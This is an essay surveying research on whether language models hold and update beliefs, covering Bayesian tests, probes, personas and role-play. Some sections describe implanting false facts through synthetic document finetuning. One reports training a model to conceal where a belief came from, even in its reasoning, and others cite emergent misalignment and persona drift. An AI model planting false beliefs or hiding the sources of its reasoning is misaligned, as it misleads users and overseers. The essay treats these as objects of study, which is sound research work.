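*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) examines this question in models that had only been pretrained. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favorite author. The researchers recorded the token probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare", first without evidence and then after the speaker had mentioned a preference for "social observers". They also recorded the probability of "social observers" when the author's name came first.

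As an invented example, suppose Shakespeare is at first three times as probable as Austen, and "social observers" is six times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The phrase should then raise the odds of Austen against Shakespeare from 1:3 to 2:1. If the odds rise only to 1:1, the model has multiplied them by 3 instead of 6. In natural logarithms, its update is 1.10 instead of the expected 1.79.

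The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over many such cases. For two possible answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, it compares

$$\ln\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}\quad\text{with}\quad\ln\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

Across 6,460 cases, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, and the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of parameter count.

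A high coefficient doesn't mean that the updates are the right size. A model that always moved half as far as it should on the logarithmic scale would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also measured the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones. The slope should be 1, but it was below 1 for every model, and 0.48 for the large Qwen model. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should raise a credence from 20 to 50 percent would raise it to only about 33 percent.

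Some of this apparent caution may come from the measurement. The probability of a phrase such as "social observers" depends on its wording as well as its meaning. This adds noise to the expected updates, and such noise flattens a slope. The slopes were indeed lower when the evidence phrases were less probable, though Imran and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

The test also depends on the order of the text. A model passes only if the relative probabilities of the two authors are the same whether the evidence comes before or after the author's name. Real writers may not treat the two orders alike, so even a perfect predictor of text could score below 1.

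### The martingale test

Conditionalization also implies that nobody should expect her credence to move in a particular direction on average. Suppose the lights are off with probability 0.8 if the restaurant is closed and 0.2 if it is open. Before Anna looks, she should expect to find them off with probability $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2=0.32$. Her credence will then be 50 percent. If she finds them on, it will be about 5.9 percent. The average is

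$$0.32\times0.50+0.68\times0.059=0.20,$$

which is her credence now. If she expected a higher average, she should already have raised her credence. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies the idea to models' predictions, using the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have finished. A model can predict the result for patient 100 directly, or first make up results for patients 51 to 99 and then predict the last one. The made-up results contain no new information, so the second method, averaged over many repetitions, should give the same prediction as the first.

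In the experiments, models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received a sequence, such as 50 results from a biased coin, and then continued it. Most models passed when they added 25 results, although GPT-4 often failed. The models' predictions drifted more often when they added 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, most models failed even on short continuations.

Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate over long continuations. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22 percent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 percent chance within 100. A model could therefore fail the test on long continuations even if it updates almost correctly at each step. The models tested are also now old, and predicting coin tosses is very different from what people normally use them for.

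In a test closer to ordinary use, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. On average, the probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the prompt already contained a few answers the model had given in fresh contexts. Training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones also reduced the drift.

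Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief state, which it can't reach immediately, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model answered 78 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50 percent when its answers were taken from the settled probabilities after repeated answering. With five earlier answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78 percent. The instruction to keep answering seems to have disturbed the model's opinion, and the later stability may only show that it had begun to copy its own answers. Stability is also easy to achieve, since a model that always gave each of four options 25 percent would never drift.

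### Overreaction and measurement error

The martingale property can also be used to test how models respond to real evidence. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line relating a model's initial credence to the change that follows. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, a pattern they call entrenchment. A negative slope suggests overreaction, because credences that have moved too far tend to come back. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 tests in which models reasoned step by step without receiving new evidence.

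Measurement error can make a rational agent appear to overreact. Suppose Anna's credence stays at 0.5, but each measurement comes out at either 0.4 or 0.6 by chance. After a measurement of 0.6, the next one will be 0.1 lower on average, and after 0.4 it will be 0.1 higher. In general, if an agent updates perfectly and the errors are independent, the measured slope is

$$-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

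where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the agent's real credences across questions and $\sigma_e$ is that of the errors. Repeated answers in Yamin and colleagues' medical experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the real credences have a standard deviation of 0.20, errors of that size produce a slope of −0.2 on their own.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this error and still found overreaction. Five frontier models planned experiments in batches, for example to find the best variant of a protein, and saw each batch's results before planning the next. Another language model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought it was that each option belonged to the best candidate.

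The researchers also compared the movement in these beliefs with the fall in uncertainty, measured by $p(1-p)$ for a credence $p$. For an agent who conditionalizes, the average squared change in $p$ equals the average fall in $p(1-p)$. In Anna's example, both are about 0.042. Someone whose credence goes from 20 percent to 80 percent and back has moved a lot without becoming more certain.

The models' beliefs moved too much at every stage, most of all after the first results. This was true whether the prompts contained the full chemical names, contained only generic labels, or left out the chemistry. A second measure, based on which experiments the models chose, gave similar results.

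Both measures may change more than the underlying credences do. A reader of the reasoning could give too much weight to the options the model happens to be discussing, and a scientist may choose an experiment to learn something rather than because she expects it to succeed. Still, the results make it unlikely that the models simply relied on what they had learned in training and ignored the data. Models may keep an opinion while they only reason about it, but change it too much when they receive new data.

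### Updating inside the network

These tests examine a model's output. The hidden-state experiments in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* looked for the updated probabilities in the activations. Consider a simple process with two hidden states, A and B. It produces the letter F with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and after each letter it switches states with probability 0.1. An observer who starts at 50 percent for A and sees an F should move to 80 percent. Allowing for a possible switch, she should then expect the process to be in A with probability

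$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74.$$

She repeats these two steps after every letter. The study gave each of six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 more complicated processes. Once a model's predictions had settled, linear probes in the best layer accounted for 83 to 99 percent of the variation in the ideal observer's probabilities, depending on the model and the process.

The researchers then replaced the probabilities recorded in the activations with those that a different sequence would have produced. The models' predictions shifted toward those that fit the inserted probabilities. Inserting unrelated probabilities had no such effect.

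This is the most direct evidence that models carry out something like conditionalization internally, but it is incomplete. The probabilities of the hidden states determine the forecast of the next letter, so the insertion may have worked by changing that forecast alone. It is unclear whether the other information in those probabilities affects later predictions. The models also predicted less accurately than their activations would have allowed. In most cases, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last few letters.

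### A secret that may not exist

A credence should also not change when no relevant evidence arrives. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Twenty Questions. The researchers gave a model ten numbers or ten objects, told it to choose one secretly, and had another model ask it yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which target it had chosen. The original conversation continued without that question.

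The reported target changed at least once in nearly every game. When the targets were numbers, it changed on 43 percent of turns for GPT-4o and 38 percent for DeepSeek V3.1. When they were objects, it changed on 23 percent for GPT-4o and 38 percent for DeepSeek. Yet GPT-4o's answers never contradicted each other within a game, so a player who saw only those answers would have had no reason to suspect a change.

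GPT-4o may never have chosen a target. A person could also answer questions without choosing one, as long as at least one candidate still fit all her answers. When the researchers asked a copy for its target, it would then have to pick one at that point. Small changes in probability could change the pick, because the models without extended reasoning always gave the most probable answer. The study also used older models, and their targets did stay fixed when the researchers wrote them into the context.

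Luo and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a Qwen model to keep its probabilities for the target close to their initial values. The target then changed on 14 percent of turns, down from 37 percent, but the model's answers still contradicted each other in every game. A different form of training reduced the share of games with contradictions to 14 percent but left the target almost as unstable as before. Neither method produced a target that both stayed the same and guided the answers, as a real choice would.

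### Implanting a false fact

When a researcher measures a model's opinion on an ordinary question, she usually doesn't know what the right measurement would be. To test her methods, she can train a model to believe something false, check whether they detect the belief, and compare the result with that from an unaltered copy of the model. Studies of people seldom have either a known belief to look for or an unaltered copy for comparison.

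In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document finetuning. They began with a false claim, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into thousands of documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of 40,000 such documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

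They compared this with two other methods. In the first, they wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. In the second, they directly edited parameters associated with the fact. They tried all three methods on 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted minor news stories or technical knowledge, and the least plausible, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

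The researchers tested generality by giving the model tasks that depended on a fact without mentioning it. For the cake fact, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training usually led the model to rely on the false facts, although less so for the least plausible ones. Direct editing mostly failed to do this.

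Models trained on documents usually kept the fact when faced with criticism and counterarguments, while prompted models often gave it up. The same happened when the researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. A Qwen model that had learned the cake fact noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, but still chose 450°F.

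Training instilled the least plausible facts less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is hard to describe as either belief or disbelief, much like the case of the person who knows a station is closed but walks there out of habit.

Conditionalization would produce some of this pattern. Suppose the documents are 1,000 times as likely if the fact is true as if it is false. They would raise a credence of 20 percent to 99.6 percent, but a credence of one in a million to only about 0.1 percent. The comparison is loose, because training adjusts parameters to predict text and doesn't calculate how likely the documents would be if the fact were false. The documents also came from a single description, so a reader who knew this probably wouldn't treat them as thousands of independent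 reports.

### What the probes detected

Slocum and colleagues also applied ordinary truth probes trained on general knowledge. After document training, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except where the claims were very implausible. The probes did the same after prompting, even though prompted models gave up the claims under pressure. So the probes may detect what a model currently treats as true, including claims it merely goes along with.

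In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any direction in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing which facts came from synthetic documents. The probes still identified most of the falsehoods, but they failed on all those about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier news.

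A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a claim was.

A researcher who implants a claim through documents knows what the claim is, but she needs further measurements to find out whether the model came to believe it. If a probe classifies the claim as false, the probe may be wrong or the implantation may have failed. The method is most informative when very different tests agree, as they did for plausible facts implanted through documents.

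### Prompts that work like training

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined training with prompting. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then tested whether the model would believe a new fact put in the same part of the prompt. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without attributing it to the prompt.

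On simple questions, the original model did this 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. When a user objected or a question presupposed the truth, the beliefs were still weaker than those produced by training on each fact separately.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates activations into the words those activations make more likely. When the original model had a false fact in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its middle layers. In the trained model, these words appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts.

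Another round of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the prompt, even in its reasoning. Measured belief generally rose, but the model may only have learned not to reveal where the fact came from. A test of belief is less informative once developers train the model to pass it.

Training can also change more than the intended belief. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of a Qwen model on matched documents that differed mainly in why people use chatbots. Most users wanted to help others in one set of documents and to exploit them in another. Each copy endorsed the account it was trained on. That account also scored as more true than the alternatives along a truth direction the researchers had found before training, and the result held when they negated the claims.

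The copies then played a game in which they could send up to 10 dollars to a partner, who received triple the amount and could return some of it. After seeing ten exchanges in which a person had exploited others, the copy trained on exploitative users sent that person 8 cents on average. It sent 7.19 dollars when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so its distrust was mostly about people.

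Other results don't fit a simple change in belief. When the partner was a chatbot user with a good record, the copy trained on exploitative users sent 3.70 dollars and the copy trained on helpful users sent 8.60, yet both expected about 15 dollars back if they sent everything. The training may have made the first copy less generous as well as less trusting. The copy trained on helpful users also sent nothing to a person with three exploitative exchanges on record but 4.30 dollars to one with ten, although more evidence of exploitation should not have made it more willing to send money.

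### Whether belief requires a rule

None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief concerns how beliefs change. A system could satisfy all four in every context and still become more confident in a claim whenever it saw evidence against it. Few people would call such a system's states beliefs, so belief seems to require some responsiveness to evidence.

Requiring a model to update by conditionalization in order to count as having beliefs would be too strict. People clearly have beliefs, yet they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, according to research that Akke and colleagues cite. Conditionalization also assumes that an agent learns some proposition for certain. If a prompt states that cakes bake at 450°F, the model can be certain only that the prompt contains that sentence, which might be a mistake, part of a story or a test. A model that abandons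 the claim when challenged may therefore be responding to the evidence more sensibly than one that defends it.

Slocum and colleagues count resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief, while He and colleagues treat a tendency to reinforce one's existing opinion as a failure of rationality. A model can meet both standards only if it resists bad arguments and yields to good ones. Testing this would require varying the quality of the arguments as well as the pressure.

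Training fits the rule of conditionalization even less well. To conditionalize is to update old credences on a newly learned proposition, and a training run has no step at which the model accepts a proposition. The model's beliefs after training can still be reasonable or unreasonable given the text it has seen, and they can guide what it does. People also acquire beliefs through upbringing and habit, without conditionalizing on any proposition.

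A model can also update its beliefs fairly well without making full use of them. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied two copies of a model that recommended flights after observing which ones a user had chosen. One copy had learned to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its early wrong guesses, and the other had learned from the user's actual choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations 84 percent of the time, and the second agreed 69 percent of the time.

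The order of the earlier choices made no significant difference for either copy, as conditionalization requires. Probes could recover credences about the user's preferences from both copies, though less accurately from the second. But the second copy's activations contained more information about those preferences than its recommendations reflected. Its main shortcoming as a believer was therefore partly in how it used its credences, which we couldn't detect by checking only how it updated them.

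## Whose belief is measured: the network, the conversation or the character

The belief an experimenter measures in a language model could belong to the trained network, to one instance of it, or to the character it is playing. When a person sincerely says that it will rain, the belief is their own. If an actor says it while playing a weather forecaster, we can ask the actor after the show whether they believe it. A language model can also play a role, but it is harder to say who would answer once the role is over.

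### A medieval physician

The trained network is the set of parameters that every conversation shares. An instance is the network together with one context, and it lasts only as long as the conversation. A character is the figure whose words the model is writing. One conversation can contain several characters, and each of them can also appear in many other conversations.

Suppose a user mentions that her play opens on Friday and asks a model to speak as a physician in the year 1300. The physician says that his patient's fever comes from too much yellow bile. Whether "it" believes this depends on whether "it" is the network, the conversation or the character. In the table, "no" means either disbelief or no opinion.

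| Claim | Network | Instance | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much yellow bile causes fevers | No | No | Yes |
| Infections cause many fevers | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user's play opens on Friday | No | Yes | No |

Each column needs a different test. The experimenter tests the character by questioning the physician. She tests the instance in the same conversation but outside the role-play, perhaps by saying that her daughter really does have a fever and asking what to do. She tests the network by asking about fevers in many fresh contexts. The table assumes that the model plays the physician but still gives sensible advice about the daughter. If it recommended bloodletting for her, the instance, like the character, would seem to believe in yellow bile.

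The network is the hardest of the three to question because it can't answer without some context. Even in a new conversation, a chatbot normally answers as the helpful assistant it learned to be in post-training, and some researchers regard that assistant as just another character.

### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) take this view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which mainly discusses models that have only been pretrained. A developer can turn such a model into a chatbot by starting every context with hidden text that describes an assistant and includes sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as that assistant plausibly would. The user's messages become part of the text, so they can gradually turn the assistant into a different character.

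Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part, because it doesn't commit to one character in advance. They give the example of Twenty Questions, where the model can name a different secret object if the user regenerates its reply. Luo and colleagues later measured this instability. Just as several objects can fit the answers so far, many characters fit the start of a conversation, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

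According to Shanahan and colleagues, the network has no beliefs, and the characters it plays only appear to have them. Suppose a model's training data ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and it says that France are the champions. A person who said this would sincerely believe something false. On their account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person speaking before Argentina's win.

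An experimenter who accepts this should say which character she is measuring and stop looking for the model's real opinion behind it. But she may still want to know what information the network stores. In another of their examples, a model is prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth, and its parameters contain the true values. A customer would want a probe that could find those values, whether or not anyone calls them the model's beliefs.

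Berger and Dung (2026) note in *Mask or Mind?* that Shanahan later suggested a milder reading. On this reading, role-play is mainly a useful way to talk about models, and some systems built on them may be best described as having beliefs and intentions. Berger and Dung also point out that claims about role-play are hard to test, because good role-play looks much like actually having beliefs and intentions, and the role-play account's predictions are often unclear.

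### One believer per conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers sets aside whether models really have beliefs. He says a system has a quasi-belief if its behavior can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. This leaves the question of which system has the quasi-beliefs we notice when we talk to a chatbot. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers answers that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

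Chalmers thinks that we are talking to what he calls a thread, which continues even if the service switches to a different model halfway through the conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. He rejects the network because it doesn't change during a conversation, although whatever we are talking to seems to learn things, and because it behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. He rejects the hardware because a computer in New York may process one message and a computer in Texas the next, while a single chip works on many conversations at once.

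Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretationism to reach a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants. They look for the beliefs and desires that best predict behavior while remaining precise and simple enough to use, and they conclude that no single set does this for the whole network. They propose that an individual instance of the model, however, wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues goals given in the prompt.

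This works well for the physician. An observer who attributes to the instance a knowledge of modern medicine and a goal of helping with a play would expect it to write about bile in the play and recommend a doctor for the user's daughter. An observer who attributed a belief in yellow bile to it would wrongly predict the second answer.

Chalmers also rejects the idea that the assistant is a role. In an exchange quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he says that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, asks what Claude is doing when it continues a transcript of John F. Kennedy speaking. It would be odd to say that Claude realizes Kennedy, but the model produces his lines by the same process as the assistant's. One could defend the distinction between role-playing and realizing by showing that the assistant is more deeply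 embedded in the network than Kennedy is.

### Characters in the activations

Beckmann and Butlin look for such a difference in research on personas, which they define as stable characters that a model returns to in unrelated conversations. In one experiment they discuss, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from roles close to the assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

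A model can play a role without taking on a new persona in this sense. When the assistant plays Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, it still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed more deeply into the character doesn't. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that an ordinary role is a thin layer over a persona, usually the assistant's.

They therefore propose two candidates besides the instance. One is the part of a conversation during which a single persona is active, so a conversation that switches from one persona to another would contain two minds in succession. The other is the machinery in the network that runs whenever a given persona is active, which would make the assistant one mind present in millions of conversations. If the physician is only a thin layer over the assistant, neither candidate believes in yellow bile.

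Their experiment shows how an instance can carry a persona through a conversation. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a ghost in the machine every time. They then moved the activations stored from the model's own earlier messages about 15 percent along the assistant direction, without changing the text. After that, it called itself a language model all ten times. The transcript alone therefore doesn't determine which character is speaking.

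Both of the new candidates have awkward consequences. When the persona changes during a conversation, the new one can still use everything the old one learned, which suggests that there was only one believer throughout. A persona shared by many conversations can hold contradictory beliefs. If one user convinces it that a minister has resigned and another convinces it that she hasn't, it believes both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. Experimenters who average credences across instances can mistake this kind of disagreement for uncertainty, since credences of 0.95 and 0.05 average 0.5.

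The evidence for distinct personas comes from only a few studies, mostly of small open models. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) also argues that the ordinary idea of an AI surely doesn't include regions of activation space. This objection matters for working out what people mean by "Claude", but less for finding which grouping of answers gives a stable measurement.

### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

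How deeply a role affects a model is partly an empirical question. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each person, they collected 120 false claims the person would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They compared these with 120 false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

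They tried four ways of creating the role. The first was to describe the character in a system prompt, the instructions at the start of a context. The second was to put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life in the context, without naming the character. The third was to fine-tune models on 300 answers in character. The fourth and most intensive, Open Character Training, trained a model to follow a written account of the character's worldview and then to describe itself as that character.

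For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. The main examples were models trained to give bad medical advice, which they tested on other kinds of false claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

Truth probes measured the effect on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. In two further tests, the researchers made the model assert a claim, then either objected that many experts disagree or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

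| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained on 300 answers played their roles convincingly, giving details such as the character's name and birthplace 98 percent of the time. But when challenged, they usually withdrew the character's false beliefs, often without leaving the role. Prompts also produced convincing characters, with little change in the probe's readings. These results support the physician table, where the character believes in yellow bile and the instance doesn't. Open Character Training makes the separation between character and instance less clear, because the model defends the character's beliefs and the probe's readings also begin to change.

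The comparison with emergent misalignment is less direct than it looks in the table. The claims tested were different. The rise of 0.28 is also only for claims about historical evils, where the effect was largest, while the other two figures in that row cover all the kinds of claim tested. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because the misaligned models still changed more than characters that Sturgeon and colleagues trained with the same method and number of examples.

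They also warn that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether the model believes it. Their figures give some reason for concern. After training on 300 answers, the character's false beliefs averaged 0.43 on Llama. Training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have averaged about 0.38 before the model was playing any character, far above 0, the average for the false statements used to set the scale. Claims about the aether may sound more plausible than those statements.

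The probe does seem to measure something that affects behavior, though. The models trained on 300 answers defended about 7 percent of claims that scored one standard deviation below the probe's average, and 27 percent of claims that scored one standard deviation above it. The truth direction was also almost perpendicular to a direction that separated claims the character would accept from claims the character would reject. So the probe wasn't just detecting what the character would say, but it could still be detecting general plausibility.

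### When the probe follows the role

An earlier study found much larger effects of role-play. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions along with each possible answer, and used a probe to score how factual each answer looked. They then calculated

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right],$$

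where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the right answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. If the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. A negative margin means that the probe mostly prefers wrong answers.

The researchers had trained the probe partly on contexts in which a user declares "opposite day" and asks for wrong answers, so that it wouldn't just detect which answer the model was supposed to give. The probe still failed in longer role-plays. In one, the model had to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god. By the end, the margin for questions about chakras was negative, and the model's own accuracy on them had fallen from 78 percent to zero. On general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same, and accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

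In a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, the readings flipped each time the model switched sides. Science fiction stories in the context changed the readings much less, even when the story was about a conscious model with the same name as the one being tested. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role-play rather than a change in belief.

The two studies may disagree partly because Sturgeon and colleagues measured activations at the end of a separate statement in a user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues measured them at the model's own answer. Beckmann and Butlin found that keeping Qwen in the assistant persona while it wrote hardly affected its activations along the assistant direction while it read the user's messages. A probe applied to those messages might therefore miss the character. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when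 they moved the statements into the model's own turn, so the place of measurement can't be the whole explanation. The long conversations, in which the model appeared to have made the strange claims itself, probably also contributed to the disagreement.

### Beliefs that belong to someone else

Even when a model isn't playing a role, it has to keep track of what the people in a text believe. If a story says that Anna thinks the cup is blue when it is really red, the model needs "blue" to predict what Anna will say and "red" to predict what she will find. A researcher who finds "blue" in the activations may have found Anna's belief instead of the model's. For example, Farquhar and colleagues' probes detected the opinion of a person mentioned in the prompt.

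Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a character's belief separate from reality. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and had them complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They then copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another and observed how the answer changed.

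One part, which the researchers call the value slot, contains the color. If the model is about to answer "blue", copying in the slot from a prompt about a red cup makes it answer "red". A slot found using questions about belief kept 89 to 95 percent of its effect on questions about reality. So the slot stores a color but doesn't record whether that is the cup's real color or only what Anna thinks.

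A different part, the router, determines which of the two the model reports. If researchers copy the router from a question about what someone thinks into the question "In fact the cup is", the model should answer "blue", the color Anna thinks the cup is, even if the prompt they copied from was about a green cup. The routers for belief and reality are nearly perpendicular, and Steele and colleagues found the same arrangement in models from three families.

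The slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. For example, in a story where Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but didn't see it repainted red, her belief about its color may be left unstated. Changing what the character had seen changed the model's answer in 99 percent of cases. In models without post-training, a slot found using stated beliefs had at least 74 percent of its usual effect on inferred ones, and the reverse was also true.

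This complicates Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition. Changing the slot changes what the model writes about the world, so the slot seems to meet the condition, but it equally changes what the model writes about Anna. A researcher looking for the model's own belief should also check that the intervention doesn't change the model's answers about other people's beliefs. In the physician example, the intervention should change what the model tells the user about fevers but not its answers about what a physician in 1300 would say.

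The physician example may not work like the cup example. In these experiments, "reality" was whatever the passage stated, whereas the model learned the causes of fever in training. The prompts were also very simple and followed only a few patterns.

### What to fix and report

An experimenter can't remove every influence of the context, but she can control and report it. She should give the full system prompt, or say that there was none, and say whether she created a role by prompting or by training. She can then ask about a claim, in the same words, in the role, outside the role in the same conversation, and in fresh contexts with no role. If the model gives the claim about yellow bile a high probability only when it plays the physician, the belief is the character's. If it still does so when the user steps outside the role to ask about her daughter, the belief belongs at least to the instance.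 If it also does so in fresh contexts, whatever the role, training has probably put the belief in the network.

The earlier conversation needs the same care. Lampinen and colleagues got similar shifts whether the model had taken part in a conversation or was given one written by another model. An experimenter can therefore write a single conversation, publish it and give it to every model she tests. In a probing study, she should also report whether the claim appeared in the user's message or the model's, and at which token she read the activations. If she uses a commercial service, she needs to make sure it doesn't switch models partway through.

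If the model reasons before answering, its reasoning is also part of the context and can change the answers considerably, as in Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment. An experimenter who wants to measure what the network tends to believe should have it reason from scratch many times and report the spread of the answers. If she wants to measure one instance, she should save a single piece of reasoning, ask copies that continue from it all her questions, and publish the reasoning with the results.
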